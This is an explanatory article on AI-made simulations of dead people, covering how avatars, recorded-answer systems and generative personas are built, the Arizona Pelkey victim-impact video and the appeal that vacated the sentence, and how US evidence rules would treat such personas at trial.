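# AI simulations of dead people in courts, classrooms and public life

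## What a simulated persona of a dead person is and how it is made

A simulated persona of a dead person is an AI-made likeness, voice or chatbot that presents itself as that person. In May 2025 a family played one at a sentencing hearing in Arizona, and an appellate court has since ordered a new sentencing because of it, as Gault reported in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (2026). School classes ask questions of recorded Holocaust survivors, and Chinese firms sell mourners a moving, speaking portrait for as little as three dollars. In the United States, the parents of Joaquin Oliver, a student killed in the 2018 Parkland school shooting, let a journalist interview an AI recreation of their son as part of their campaign for gun control.

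These cases differ most in who composed the words. In a scripted avatar, a synthetic face and voice deliver text that a living person wrote. The Arizona video was a scripted avatar. Stacey Wales, sister of the dead man, Christopher Pelkey, told Gault that she wrote the words herself, without AI. In a recorded-answer system, software picks which answer to play from an interview that the source person (the dead person whom the persona represents) recorded while alive. In a generative persona, a language model of the kind behind ChatGPT composes a new reply to each question in imitation of the source person.

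A user cannot always tell these apart. For example, two chatbots described in *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) would look much alike to someone typing to them. The futurist Ray Kurzweil built "Fredbot" to represent his late father, Fred, and it answers only with exact quotations from letters and other material that Fred left. The engineer Eugenia Kuyda trained a neural network on text messages from her friend Roman, who had died in an accident, and it wrote new messages in his style. Fredbot belongs with the recorded-answer systems, although Fred wrote his sentences to other people, about other things.

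Most of the existing terms developed around chatbots like these. *Griefbot*, *deathbot* and *deadbot* usually mean a chatbot that someone else builds after a person's death, from texts the person wrote for other purposes, so that the bereaved can talk to it. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) dates the early prototypes to the mid-2010s and gives Kuyda's 2016 bot as a notable example. Morris and Brubaker introduced *generative ghost* for an AI agent that represents a dead person, produces new content in character, comments on events after the death and may carry out tasks in the world. People could build such an agent of themselves before dying. None of these terms suits a courtroom video. Spitale and Germani define their own term, *digital ghost*, by the ability to interact, but count the Arizona video as one, although nobody in the courtroom could ask it anything.

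### Face, voice and lips

The maker of a scripted avatar needs a text, a picture and some sound. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion is already trained on faces in general, but the maker has to train it further on one person's face. According to Notebookcheck's *Arizona court accepts AI video statement from a deceased victim*, Pelkey's family used Stable Diffusion with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. LoRA leaves the model's original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. The tuned model uses W + BA in place of a weight matrix W, where B and A are thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. A modest set of photographs can be enough for this training.

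Michigan Public's *Family shows AI video of slain victim as an impact statement* (2025) reports that the family had only a video of about four and a half minutes, a funeral photograph and Wales's script to work with. Wales's husband Tim and his business partner Scott Yentzer digitally removed the sunglasses from Pelkey's hat and trimmed his beard, which the software had trouble with. Pelkey's laugh was hard to recreate because most clips of him had background noise.

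Voice cloning now needs far less recorded speech. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a model, available for anyone to download, that copies a voice from a three-second clip. An encoder turns the clip into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that characterises the voice. The model then reads the script and predicts speech as a stream of discrete codes, which a decoder turns into sound. One version uses 12.5 steps per second of speech, with sixteen codes in each step. One code mainly represents what the voice is saying, and the other fifteen represent acoustic detail such as rhythm and intonation. If the maker also supplies a transcript of the clip, the model can use the two together as an example to continue, which keeps more of the speaker's delivery. The fastest version starts speaking in about a tenth of a second, quick enough for live conversation. Three seconds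 can hardly show how someone sounded when joking or grieving, so the model has to fill in the rest from its training data, which is more than five million hours of speech, nearly all of it from other people.

The maker then matches the lips to the audio. If the family has real footage, the maker can change only the mouth. Software masks the lower face in each frame, uses a diffusion model (one that makes an image by removing noise step by step) to fill the gap with lips that fit the audio, and pastes the result back into the frame. If there is only a photograph, the model must animate the whole portrait, generating the head movements and expressions too. *EditYourself* (2026) describes diffusion models as the usual basis for generating a talking head from a single image or video.

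*Beyond Lip Sync* (Tang, 2026) reports that current systems render an average mouth, with smooth lips and a neat row of teeth, and that a viewer who knows the person notices at once. Tang's remedy is to give the model frames from other recordings of the same person, preferably with the teeth showing, and to train it against a second model that rejects realistic mouths belonging to other people. A family with only one closed-lipped photograph has no such frames. Relatives are also the most likely to notice the difference, while a judge or a stranger who never met the person would miss it.

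The separate steps of making a voice and making a video have begun to merge. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) adapts a model that generates video and sound together from a written description. With one extra layer, some further training and a short reference recording, the model can speak in a chosen voice. On 674 pairings of speaker and text, it matched the speakers' voices more closely than five dedicated voice-cloning systems did.

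### Matching questions to recorded answers

In a recorded-answer system, most of the labour goes into the interview. For Dimensions in Testimony, its collection of conversations with Holocaust survivors and other witnesses, the USC Shoah Foundation asks each person about 1,000 questions in front of a green screen and stores every answer as a separate clip. It promises not to edit or alter what the person said. *New Dimensions in Testimony* (Traum, Jones and colleagues, 2015) describes an early interview. The survivor wore identical outfits on successive days so that clips from different sessions would fit together. He also recorded several versions of some stories, and a stock of polite non-answers for questions he had not covered.

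Their system turned a spoken question into text, predicted which words a fitting answer would contain and ranked the clips by how well they matched. Newer versions compare meanings. Bass Lab's *A Partnership with the USC Digital Repository* explains that a model converts every recorded question and answer into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that "dad" and "father" have similar vectors. It converts the visitor's question in the same way and finds the closest match. Closeness between two vectors q and a is often measured by the cosine of the angle between them, q·a / (|q||a|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If nothing scores above a set threshold, the system plays a fallback such as "I wasn't asked that in my interview."

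*Time-Offset Interaction with a Holocaust Survivor* (Artstein, Traum and colleagues, 2014) stresses that every reply in such a system is a genuine statement by a real person. Each clip is genuine, but the conversation may still misrepresent the person. If the software requires a close match between question and clip, the persona becomes evasive, and if it accepts a loose match, it can play a real answer to the wrong question. Traum and colleagues found that more than 1,700 recorded utterances could cover 95% of visitors' questions, but that the software chose an appropriate reply only a little over two-thirds of the time. Most of the misses were harmless non-answers. The others deserve more attention than their number suggests, because authentic footage can produce a false statement. For example, the software could play "yes, I forgave them", said about one group of people, in reply to a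 question about another.

### Getting a language model to speak as someone

The simplest way to make a generative persona is a persona prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, built personas this way for 16 bereaved volunteers. Each volunteer described a dead relative or friend, and a researcher gave the description to GPT-4 with an instruction to reply as that person, in the first person. Each persona was based on one mourner's memory and whatever the model added, and the method required none of the dead person's own writing.

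With retrieval, the maker stores letters, messages and interviews as vectors, much as the survivor system does. The software then finds the passages closest to each question and pastes them into the prompt. The model still writes the answer, which can misrepresent those passages.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, adjusting its weights so that each word in the person's messages becomes more probable given the words before it. Formally, it minimises the sum of −log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁) over the text. The model learns slang, greetings and sentence length well, but facts much less reliably. The style it learns also depends on who the messages were written to, so a model tuned on texts to a close friend may sound nothing like the way the person spoke to their mother or would have addressed a court.

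Makers can combine all of these methods, and in any combination the model will answer questions the archive doesn't cover by drawing on patterns in other people's writing. Morris and Brubaker treat this as part of what defines a generative ghost, while Melanie Foote of Kentucky's public defence agency sees it as the danger. She told Martinson (2025), in *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*, that judges might admit statements generated from a victim's texts and emails without understanding how they differ from the Pelkey video. Her worry is reasonable, because a maker can run a model's output through the same voice and lip software, and the finished video would look no different from one scripted by a person.

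A prompt can also make the model talk about the dead person in the third person, like a family archivist. Manning and colleagues ran a second version of their chatbot this way. Strictly, this version is not a simulated persona, because it does not present itself as the person, but participants often talked to it as if it did.

### Three questions that sort the cases

How a persona should be judged depends mostly on who wrote its words, whether the person it simulates took part while alive, and who the audience is.

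A persona's words can have more than one author. In Manning and colleagues' study, the replies depended on GPT-4, the volunteer's description and a researcher who lightly edited the output. All of these personas produce what can be called attributed statements, which are presented as the source person's own regardless of who or what composed them.

Morris and Brubaker distinguish first-party ghosts, which people make of themselves, from third-party ghosts, which others make of them with or without authority, such as a clause in a will. Leaving data behind is a much weaker form of participation than making or authorising a persona. Fred Kurzweil wrote the letters but never agreed to be made into a chatbot. Eva Kor, a survivor who died in 2019, sat for the Dimensions in Testimony interview, in which interviewees can take breaks or stop the recording.

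The audience matters because only some listeners can correct a persona. Fred's descendants may recognise a misleading quotation, but a pupil who never met the survivor cannot check what the persona says. Nor can a judge, whose decision also affects a third person. The audience can also change. Oliver's parents first used the recreation privately, to hear their son's voice again, and it later appeared on television.

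| Persona | Who wrote the words | Did the source person take part while alive? | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelkey video | His sister | No | Judge and both families, later YouTube viewers |
| Eva Kor's recorded interview | Kor | Yes | School classes |
| Fredbot | Fred Kurzweil, for other readers | No | His descendants |
| Roman bot | Neural network trained on his texts | No | The public |
| First-person chatbots in Manning and colleagues' study | GPT-4, lightly edited | No | One bereaved volunteer each |

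### The people and firms involved

Each persona involves several parties, and the Arizona case had all of them. Pelkey was the source person and Wales the scriptwriter. Tim Wales and Yentzer were the makers who assembled the persona, and the providers were whoever supplied the software they used. YouTube became the platform, the service that carries a persona to the public, when Wales posted the video there. The judge was the audience whose reaction had consequences, and some of the relatives had written their own statements.

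One person can hold two of these positions, as Wales did. Nobody is fully the scriptwriter of a generative persona, because the provider trained the model, the maker wrote the prompt, and the user asked the question that led to the reply. The ethicists Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, whom Morris and Brubaker discuss, use a shorter list of data donors, data recipients and interactants. That list works for chatbots but has no obvious place for someone who writes a speech for a dead person.

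### What sits close to a simulated persona

A recorded will plays back the source person's own speech in the order they chose. In a recorded-answer system, software selects which recorded passage to play for each question.

An actor's portrayal may use invented words, but the audience can see that somebody else is performing. Traum and colleagues describe the "Synthetic Interview" of the late 1990s, which let users question a historical character by playing clips of an actor in the role. *Ben Franklin's Ghost*, a later system built on the idea, ran in Philadelphia from 2005 to 2007. It worked much like the survivor interviews, except that it showed an actor instead of the person being portrayed.

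A biographical film contains invented dialogue, which viewers expect, and its credits name the writer and the cast. A documentary reconstruction stages an event to present a claim about what happened, usually with a narrator or a caption, and does not speak as the dead person. A simulated persona has no visible performer and often no credited writer. Labels only partly make up for this. The Pelkey video opened with a statement that AI had recreated him from his picture and voice profile, but the statement did not name who wrote the words.

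A synthetic voice reading a letter that the dead person wrote is the hardest case to classify. Jennifer Sellitti, New Jersey's chief public defender, objected to the Pelkey video, but she told Martinson that the family could have had the avatar read something Pelkey had written about forgiveness. Suppose a soldier once wrote to his brother, about a family quarrel, "I've let it go", and after his death his relatives have a cloned voice read the line to the man who killed him. The soldier's only part was writing the words. The software set the pace and stress, and the relatives chose the letter and a listener he never addressed. The reading is best described as a true quotation in a manufactured performance. It is good evidence of what he wrote to his brother but very poor evidence of what he would have said to his killer. A relative could give the court the same evidence by reading the letter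 aloud, with its date and addressee, without inventing a tone of voice for him.

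## The Pelkey video: an Arizona sentence given and vacated

At the sentencing of Christopher Pelkey's killer, Pelkey's brother read out something Pelkey had written. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI likeness of him delivered a script she had written. In September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals threw out the sentence because of the video.

### What a victim may tell a sentencing court

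A victim impact statement is what a crime victim, or a dead victim's family, tells the court at sentencing about the harm the crime did. In *In Defense of Victim Impact Statements* (2009), Paul Cassell, a law professor and former federal judge, argued that these statements inform the judge, may help the victim recover, may teach the offender what the crime did, and make people more likely to think the sentence fair. Only the first of these reasons concerns getting the sentence right, so a statement can serve the other three and still mislead the judge.

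The US Supreme Court at first kept victim impact statements out of death penalty cases. In *Booth v. Maryland* (1987), a jury was deciding whether to sentence John Booth to death for killing an elderly couple, and the prosecutor read it a report of how the couple's family felt about the killings and about Booth. The Court held, five to four, that this violated the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Justice Powell reasoned that a killer often knows nothing about the victim's family, and that a death sentence should not depend on whether the victim left relatives or how well they express themselves. He added that a defendant can hardly answer such evidence without attacking the victim's character.

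The Court abandoned most of this four years later, by six votes to three, in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991). Pervis Payne had killed a woman and her two-year-old daughter, and the grandmother told the jury how the surviving little boy cried for them. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that a defendant may put nearly anything about his own life before the jury, so the state may show that the victim was a particular person too. *Payne* left a limit in place. If a statement is so unduly prejudicial that it makes the proceeding fundamentally unfair, the constitutional guarantee of due process entitles the defendant to relief. (The Court also did not disturb *Booth*'s rule that relatives may not tell a capital jury what they think of the defendant or what sentence they want.)

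In most sentencings, a judge decides and the death penalty is not at issue. Victims' relatives may say more than they can in capital cases, and in Arizona they may ask for a particular sentence. The due process limit still applies.

After *Payne*, families began to bring films to court. A Texas jury watched a seventeen-minute montage of about 140 photographs of a murdered man, many from his childhood, set to music that included the theme song from *Titanic*. In *Salazar v. State* (2002), the state's highest criminal court held that the trial judge should not have admitted it. The California Supreme Court was more lenient in *People v. Kelly* (2007), where a mother narrated a twenty-minute film about her daughter, with music by Enya and a closing scene of riders on horseback. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Kelly's case, so there is no national rule on tribute films. Both films used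 real pictures of the victims, and the courts were considering how much emotion a family may add with music and editing.

Arizona gives crime victims unusually strong rights. Its voters wrote victims' rights into the state constitution in 1990, including the right to be heard at sentencing. When the victim is dead, that right passes to close relatives. Under state statute, a victim who gives a statement is not a witness, need not show it to either side beforehand and is not cross-examined, though both sides may respond. The family's lawyer, Jessica Gattuso, told the Associated Press that victims may use any digital format for their statements.

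These rules let Wales say almost anything as herself, in almost any form, but none provides for a statement by the person who died.

### From the red light to the sentence

Pelkey and Gabriel Horcasitas stopped at the same red light on the afternoon of 13 November 2021. Pelkey got out of his truck and walked towards Horcasitas's car, and Horcasitas shot him. Horcasitas claimed self-defence. A jury found him guilty in 2023, but he was retried because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), which quotes the appeal ruling at length. The second trial opened on 11 March 2025, according to the Arizona Court of Appeals' docket for *State v. Horcasitas* (2026). The second jury also rejected self-defence and convicted Horcasitas of reckless manslaughter.

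PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) recounts that Wales had trouble writing her own statement for the sentencing, which led to the idea of having her brother speak. She told Gattuso about the finished video only the night before the hearing. Gattuso told NPR, in a story carried by WBHM as *After an Arizona man was shot*, that she had never heard of anyone doing this in an Arizona court and worried about how people would receive it. She changed her mind when she watched it.

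Horcasitas's lawyer, Jason Lamm, told KVIA that nobody gave the defence advance notice of the AI video. Arizona's victims' rights statute did not require it.

Ten people spoke in support of Pelkey at the hearing on 1 May 2025, and the video came last, according to OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025). The judge, Todd Lang, also had nearly 50 letters from family and friends. CBS News reported at the time that the family had asked him for the maximum sentence.

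The avatar first said that AI had recreated Pelkey, then thanked the people who had written statements or come to court. The video also included real footage of Pelkey. The script called the video "a true representation" of who Pelkey was, in contrast to how the courtroom had portrayed him. The avatar then told Horcasitas that "in another life, we probably could have been friends" and that it believed in forgiveness.

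"I loved that AI," Lang said from the bench, and he called the video genuine. He said that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness of Mr. Horcasitas reflects the character I heard about today." He told the relatives that the video also reflected on them, because they had been angry and had demanded the maximum sentence, yet "you allowed Chris to speak from his heart as you saw it." He added that he hadn't heard Pelkey ask for the maximum.

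Lang imposed a sentence of 10.5 years, which he acknowledged was "more than the State asked for." According to the appeal ruling, the defence had asked for seven years and the prosecution for nine. Some press reports put the prosecution's request at nine and a half, and the ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* put the sentence one year above the request. The 10.5 years was the presumptive term, the one an Arizona judge starts from before considering reasons to go up or down. Lang could not have gone higher because the state had alleged no aggravating factors.

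Lamm filed a notice of appeal within hours.

### How the appeal judges reasoned

The appeal took seventeen months, more than two of them spent settling what the trial record contained. Kristen Reller, who represented Horcasitas on appeal, argued that Lang had violated due process by relying on the video. She said a lifelike recreation gave invented statements "authority and authenticity" and had an undue emotional and psychological effect on the judge. The state answered that the video was reliable because it reflected what Wales believed her brother would have said, because the two had been close, and because it agreed with Pelkey's own statement that his brother had read out. CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* reports that prosecutors and Gattuso also defended the video as an accurate representation of Pelkey's character.

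On 30 September 2026, Presiding Judge D. Steven Williams and Judges Anni Hill Foster and David Weinzweig upheld the conviction, vacated the sentence and sent the case back for resentencing. They noted that no Arizona case had yet dealt with an AI depiction of a victim as impact evidence.

The appeal judges first had to decide how strict a test to apply. Lamm had not objected when Wales played the video, and appeal courts don't normally consider complaints that were never raised with the trial judge. Arizona makes an exception for fundamental error. Under *State v. Escalante* (2018), a defendant who did not object must show an error that went to the foundation of the case, took away an essential right or made a fair hearing impossible. On the first two grounds, he must also show that the error harmed him. Horcasitas won under this demanding test. It would have been easier for everyone if Lamm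 had objected or Lang had stopped the video unprompted. According to KVIA, an appellate judge in New York stopped a video that same spring when a plaintiff tried to have an AI avatar argue his case.

The panel then compared the video with *State v. Rose* (2013), in which the Arizona Supreme Court reviewed a death sentence for the murder of a police officer. The impact evidence in that case included photographs of the officer's young children at his grave. The Supreme Court thought the photographs came close to the line but let the sentence stand. The panel wrote, "The AI video crossed that line." Unlike the photographs, the video did not record a real event, and the panel called it a depiction of Pelkey and his thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister."

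Pictures of children at a graveside are surely harder to watch than a man in a baseball cap talking about friendship and God, so the Pelkey video might well have passed if the test were only how much emotion the material produces. Several headlines used the phrase "undue emotional weight", which came from Horcasitas's argument, but the panel objected mainly to attribution. The lawyer Evan Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, also reads the ruling as finding the synthetic part unreliable because it presented the sister's imagined statements as coming directly from the victim.

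The panel wrote that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed Pelkey would say and Pelkey's own voice. When a sister says "I think he would have forgiven you", a judge hears a belief, and can ask how well she knew him and what she hopes to achieve. The video removed the cue to ask those questions. The state's three arguments for reliability don't really address this, because they are all reasons to trust Wales. The points that Pelkey was a forgiving man and had written something in that spirit are decent evidence of his character, but much weaker evidence that he would have forgiven this particular man for killing him, which he could hardly have written about.

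The opening announcement did not help either. "No disclaimer could cure that error," the panel wrote, citing the avatar's claim to be a true representation. The announcement did not identify the script's author, and the script's later assurance of its own accuracy weakened it. But the real footage of Pelkey was permissible. If Wales had played those clips and then spoken in her own voice, it is hard to see what grounds Horcasitas would have had for an appeal.

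On the question of harm, the panel admitted that the record did not show exactly how the video had affected Lang's calculation, but said "there is no question it played a role." It relied on his remarks from the bench and concluded that the video had prejudiced Horcasitas enough to make the sentencing "fundamentally unfair", which is close to the language of *Payne*.

### Whether the video lengthened the sentence

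The avatar forgave the defendant, yet he received a longer sentence than the prosecution wanted. One could conclude that the video had no effect, or even that it was favorable to him.

The video cannot have helped Horcasitas, at least on the manslaughter term. Lang could not legally go above 10.5 years, so without the video he would have imposed either the same term or a shorter one. Whether it would have been shorter is uncertain, and there are decent reasons to doubt it. Two juries had found Horcasitas guilty, ten people had spoken for Pelkey in court, the family wanted the maximum, and 10.5 years was the legal starting point.

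Lang's remarks suggest how a message of forgiveness could lengthen a sentence. He praised the relatives for letting Pelkey speak of forgiveness although they were angry. A family that does this looks fair-minded, and judges tend to give more weight to requests from fair-minded people. Here, the family requested the maximum sentence. The video may also have a simpler effect, since the kinder the man on the screen seems, the worse his killing seems. Both effects are possible even if the judge understands the technology, and neither would be visible in a transcript.

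Horcasitas had also pleaded guilty to endangerment and received more than two years for it. Lamm told Martinson that Lang made the two terms concurrent, though the state wanted them served one after the other. Nine years followed by more than two would have come to over eleven, so Horcasitas received less time overall than the state had sought. The talk of forgiveness may have moved Lang towards concurrent terms, in which case the video both helped and harmed Horcasitas. However, nothing in Lang's reported remarks links the forgiveness to the concurrent terms.

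Nobody can show from this evidence that the video lengthened Horcasitas's sentence. The ruling is still defensible, because due process protects a defendant from a sentence with an unfair basis as well as from an excessive one. In *Townsend v. Burke* (1948) the US Supreme Court overturned the sentence of a man who had no lawyer and whose judge had relied on a false account of his criminal record. In *United States v. Tucker* (1972) it ordered a resentencing because the judge had counted earlier convictions that were constitutionally invalid, and the sentence might have been different if he had known. Neither man had to prove what he would otherwise have received. The remedy, a new sentencing, also takes only a day or so, whereas Horcasitas's second trial ran for over two weeks.

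The ruling's weak point is the phrase "played a role," which covers everything from determining the sentence to prompting a gracious remark from the judge. A later court could read the ruling as vacating any sentence whose judge has spoken warmly about an avatar. The court would have done better to say that the sentence exceeded both sides' requests, that the judge had credited the dead man with words he never spoke, and that the two together were enough to vacate it.

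If a judge hears a forgiving avatar and takes three years off the sentence, the error of attribution is the same, but the defendant has no reason to appeal and the relatives who made the video are unlikely to. Appeals will therefore mostly correct cases in which an avatar seems to have hurt someone.

### The defence of the video, and its critics

At the time, Maura Grossman of the University of Waterloo, who studies AI in legal cases, told NPR that the video raised no major legal or ethical issue because it was shown to a judge rather than a jury and the family had not submitted it as evidence. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, told the broadcaster AZFamily that the video's value outweighed its prejudicial effect in this case, but that he could imagine such videos being very prejudicial in other cases.

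Grossman's point has a lot of legal tradition behind it. Arizona courts presume that a judge can set aside irrelevant and inflammatory material that might sway a jury. But Lang rebutted that presumption by talking so freely about the video. If he had watched it without comment and imposed the same 10.5 years, the appeal would probably have failed. That result is slightly uncomfortable because it rewards judges for keeping their reasons to themselves.

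On appeal, the state and the family argued instead that the video was clearly the work of Pelkey's sister and no different from other videos shown at sentencings, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). Lang's remark that the family had let Pelkey speak "as you saw it" supports them, because he evidently knew he was watching the family's idea of Pelkey. Yet in the same speech he talked of *his* obvious forgiveness, meaning Pelkey's, so he responded to the words as the dead man's even though he knew who had written them. That seems to me the best evidence from this hearing that the panel was right about the disclaimer. One judge's reaction can't settle whether any disclaimer could work, which is a question for experiments.

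The public defender Jennifer Sellitti, one of the critics, had wanted the avatar to use only Pelkey's own writing. Her suggestion looks stronger now that the ruling has made clear that the judge had already heard Pelkey's written words from his brother. The video added a message to Horcasitas, the part that had no source except Wales.

Wales told Gault that she respects the decision and does not think the video was wrong. She had meant to sway the judge, and asked whether anyone leaves a cinema complaining that the film was too powerful. She argued that a two-hour sentencing hearing has to convey a 37-year life to someone who never met the man, and that families should have every opportunity to do that. She noted that no jury ever saw the video and that she made it only after the guilty verdict. She also thought the soundbite was unfair to Lang, who by her account spoke for about half an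 hour and mentioned the video once, though he refers to it several times in the passages in the ruling. She compared AI to photography, which by her estimate took about fifteen years and five landmark cases to win acceptance in court.

Her complaint about the short hearing deserves sympathy, and *Payne* partly supports it by allowing a family to show who the victim was. The cinema comparison is less persuasive, because a film audience does not decide a prison sentence. The panel applied much the same distinction that photographs raise, accepting the recordings of Pelkey and rejecting the part of the video that was not a recording.

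Wales plans to read the same script at the new hearing, in her own voice. "Chris's sentiment does not change. The delivery method will," she said. It is reasonable that the same sentences are lawful when she speaks them and unlawful when the avatar does, because they make different claims. When Wales says "I believe in forgiveness," she is making a claim about her brother, and if she is wrong about him, the judge has only been given a mistaken opinion. When the avatar says it, the sentence is presented as Pelkey's own report of what he feels, and he made no such report.

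The ruling would not prevent a woman whose attacker damaged her throat from having a cloned voice read her own statement, because the words and the wish to say them are hers. If a father reads aloud a first-person letter he has written "from" his dead son, the attribution is as false as in the Pelkey video, but everyone can see that the father is speaking, so they can still tell his beliefs about his son from his son's own voice. An avatar reading a letter the dead person really wrote, like the soldier's to his brother, would avoid the objection that a sister imagined the words, but not the doubts about an invented tone and listener.

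Lang could have announced the sentence and then let the family play the video to Horcasitas. This could also have preserved much of what the family valued. Gattuso told NPR she expected the message of forgiveness to affect everyone in the room, including the man who fired the shot, and Wales has said that making the video helped with healing. Neither benefit depends on the judge seeing the video before he decides. A family that wants to influence the length of the sentence would object to this order, and Wales did want to influence it.

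### The new sentencing, and courts elsewhere

As of 6 October 2026 the new hearing had no firm date. According to Gault, Lang is due to preside, which is awkward because he found the video so moving and must now disregard it when he sentences Horcasitas. The maximum is 10.5 years, so he can repeat the old term or shorten it. If he repeats it and gives reasons that do not mention the video, Horcasitas will have little left to appeal. The press does not appear to have reported a new sentence or a petition to the Arizona Supreme Court by early December 2026.

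Courts in other states may follow the ruling but don't have to. Pennsylvania court officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that they knew of no comparable use of AI in any case in the state. The state's lawyers' associations had issued a joint opinion on the ethics of AI, but it gave no guidance on such use.

An Australian court would probably have settled whether the video was acceptable before it was played. In Victoria, under the Sentencing Act 1991, a victim makes an impact statement by statutory declaration, a written promise that the contents are true. The victim may attach photographs, drawings, poems and other material about the effect of the crime. Both sides receive copies before the hearing, and the defence may ask to cross-examine the person who made the statement. Wales could have declared how her brother's death affected her, but she could not easily have declared that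 he forgave his killer, and defence counsel would have had time to point this out. New South Wales also requires a written statement, and a bereaved relative's statement there concerns the effect of the death on the family.

Australian judges are also wary of giving forgiveness much influence, even when it comes from a living victim. In *R v Palu* (2002) the New South Wales Court of Criminal Appeal held that a victim's attitude cannot control the sentence, since the crime is also an offence against the community. A judge who follows that rule would give little weight to forgiveness that a relative has scripted for the dead. The family might still get permission to show photographs or home video. Arizona lacked the procedural safeguard of showing the material to the defence in advance and having the judge rule on it before it is played in court.

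## Could a simulated person give evidence at a trial?

At a trial, unlike at the Arizona sentencing, the judge normally rules on a disputed exhibit before the jury sees it. The Federal Rules of Evidence govern trials in federal courts, and most states, including Arizona, model their own rules on them. Under Rule 1101, nearly all of the federal rules do not apply at sentencing. In *Williams v. New York* (1949), where a judge had sentenced a man to death partly on information from people the man never got to question, the US Supreme Court reasoned that a judge choosing a punishment needs the fullest possible picture of the offender. Jurors have to decide whether a particular event happened, and in a criminal case they must be sure beyond reasonable doubt, so material that a sentencing judge may weigh freely can be too unreliable for them.

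A simulated persona cannot be a witness. Rule 603 requires every witness to swear or affirm to tell the truth, and a witness who lies risks prosecution for perjury, which an avatar cannot face. The jury can see the persona only as an exhibit, which a living person must offer and defend.

### One message in four forms

Suppose Frank shot his neighbour Joe dead after months of argument about a fence. Frank claims self-defence and says that Joe came at him in a rage. The prosecutor wants the jury to hear that Joe had calmed down: "I'm not angry with Frank any more." There are four ways to present the message:

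- Joe's sister Anna reads it from the witness stand, reworded as her own belief about her brother.
- An avatar of Joe reads it from a letter that Joe wrote to a friend in the week he died.
- The avatar speaks it from a script that Anna wrote.
- A language model trained on Joe's messages generates it when someone types "How do you feel about Frank?"

Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Joe's mood is relevant because a calm man is less likely to attack. In *United States v. Brown* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, listed self-defence among the defences that can make a victim's state of mind relevant. The forgiveness in the Pelkey video would not be relevant, because a dead man's imagined feelings about his own killing cannot help a jury decide whether the killing was a crime.

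Anna's belief and Joe's letter are both relevant. Anna's script is relevant only as far as her belief is. The generated answer is relevant only if it has some connection with how Joe felt that week. There may be a slight connection if his last messages mention a truce, but there is none if the archive stops a year before the shooting.

### Personal knowledge

Under Rule 602 a witness may testify about something only if there is enough evidence for the jury to find that the witness has personal knowledge of it. Anna can describe what she saw and heard, such as Joe laughing about the fence over dinner. Rule 701 lets ordinary witnesses give opinions that rest on their own perceptions, so a judge would probably allow her to say that he no longer seemed angry. If she had not seen or spoken to him for six months, the judge should not let her say this.

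Joe's letter easily meets the requirement because he knew his own feelings. The avatar has no knowledge, and Anna's script for it can be no better than her knowledge.

The rule matters most when the script goes beyond feelings. Only Joe and Frank knew what happened at the fence, and a persona makes it tempting to supply Joe's account for him. If Anna wrote "I had my hands up when he fired", the avatar would appear to give an eyewitness account, although Anna was not there. A language model trained on messages Joe sent before the shooting has no information about the shooting either.

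### Hearsay

Rule 801 defines hearsay as a statement that someone made outside the current trial and that a party offers to prove that its content is true. The person who made the statement is called the declarant. Rule 802 bars hearsay unless an exception applies, mainly because the jury cannot watch the other side cross-examine the declarant.

Anna's testimony about her own belief is not hearsay, because she gives it on the stand. Joe is the declarant of the letter, which is hearsay but falls under an exception. Rule 803(3) admits a person's statement of their feelings or intentions at the time, whether or not the person is still alive. The exception goes back to *Mutual Life Insurance Co. v. Hillmon* (1892), a dispute about whose body lay in a Kansas grave. The insurers said the body was Frederick Walters's, and had letters in which Walters told his family and fiancée that he meant to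 travel with the insured man, John Hillmon. The Supreme Court held that the jury should have seen the letters. The exception doesn't cover memories. If Joe had written "Frank pointed a gun at me on Tuesday", the prosecutor could not use Rule 803(3) to prove that Frank did so.

When the avatar speaks Anna's script, Anna is the declarant, because she wrote the words and meant them as an assertion. The avatar only transmits them, as a loudspeaker would. Anna made the statement before the trial, so it is hearsay even if she is in the courtroom. The exception for feelings does not apply, because it covers only the declarant's own feelings and these are supposed to be Joe's.

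When a model writes the words, it is harder to say who the declarant is. Joe never made the statement, and the engineers who built the model asserted nothing about Frank. Rule 801 defines a statement as a *person's* assertion, which suggests there is no declarant. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), prosecutors used a Google Earth image to show on which side of the Mexican border agents had arrested a man. The program had used GPS coordinates to place a pin on the map, and a federal appeals court held that the pin was not hearsay. The court added that a pin placed and labelled by hand would have been hearsay. Anna's script resembles the hand-labelled pin, and the generated answer resembles the automatic one.

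The committee of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules takes a similar view. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that the hearsay rule probably does not cover AI output, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Oddly, Anna's script is hearsay even though its author could be questioned, while the generated answer probably is not.

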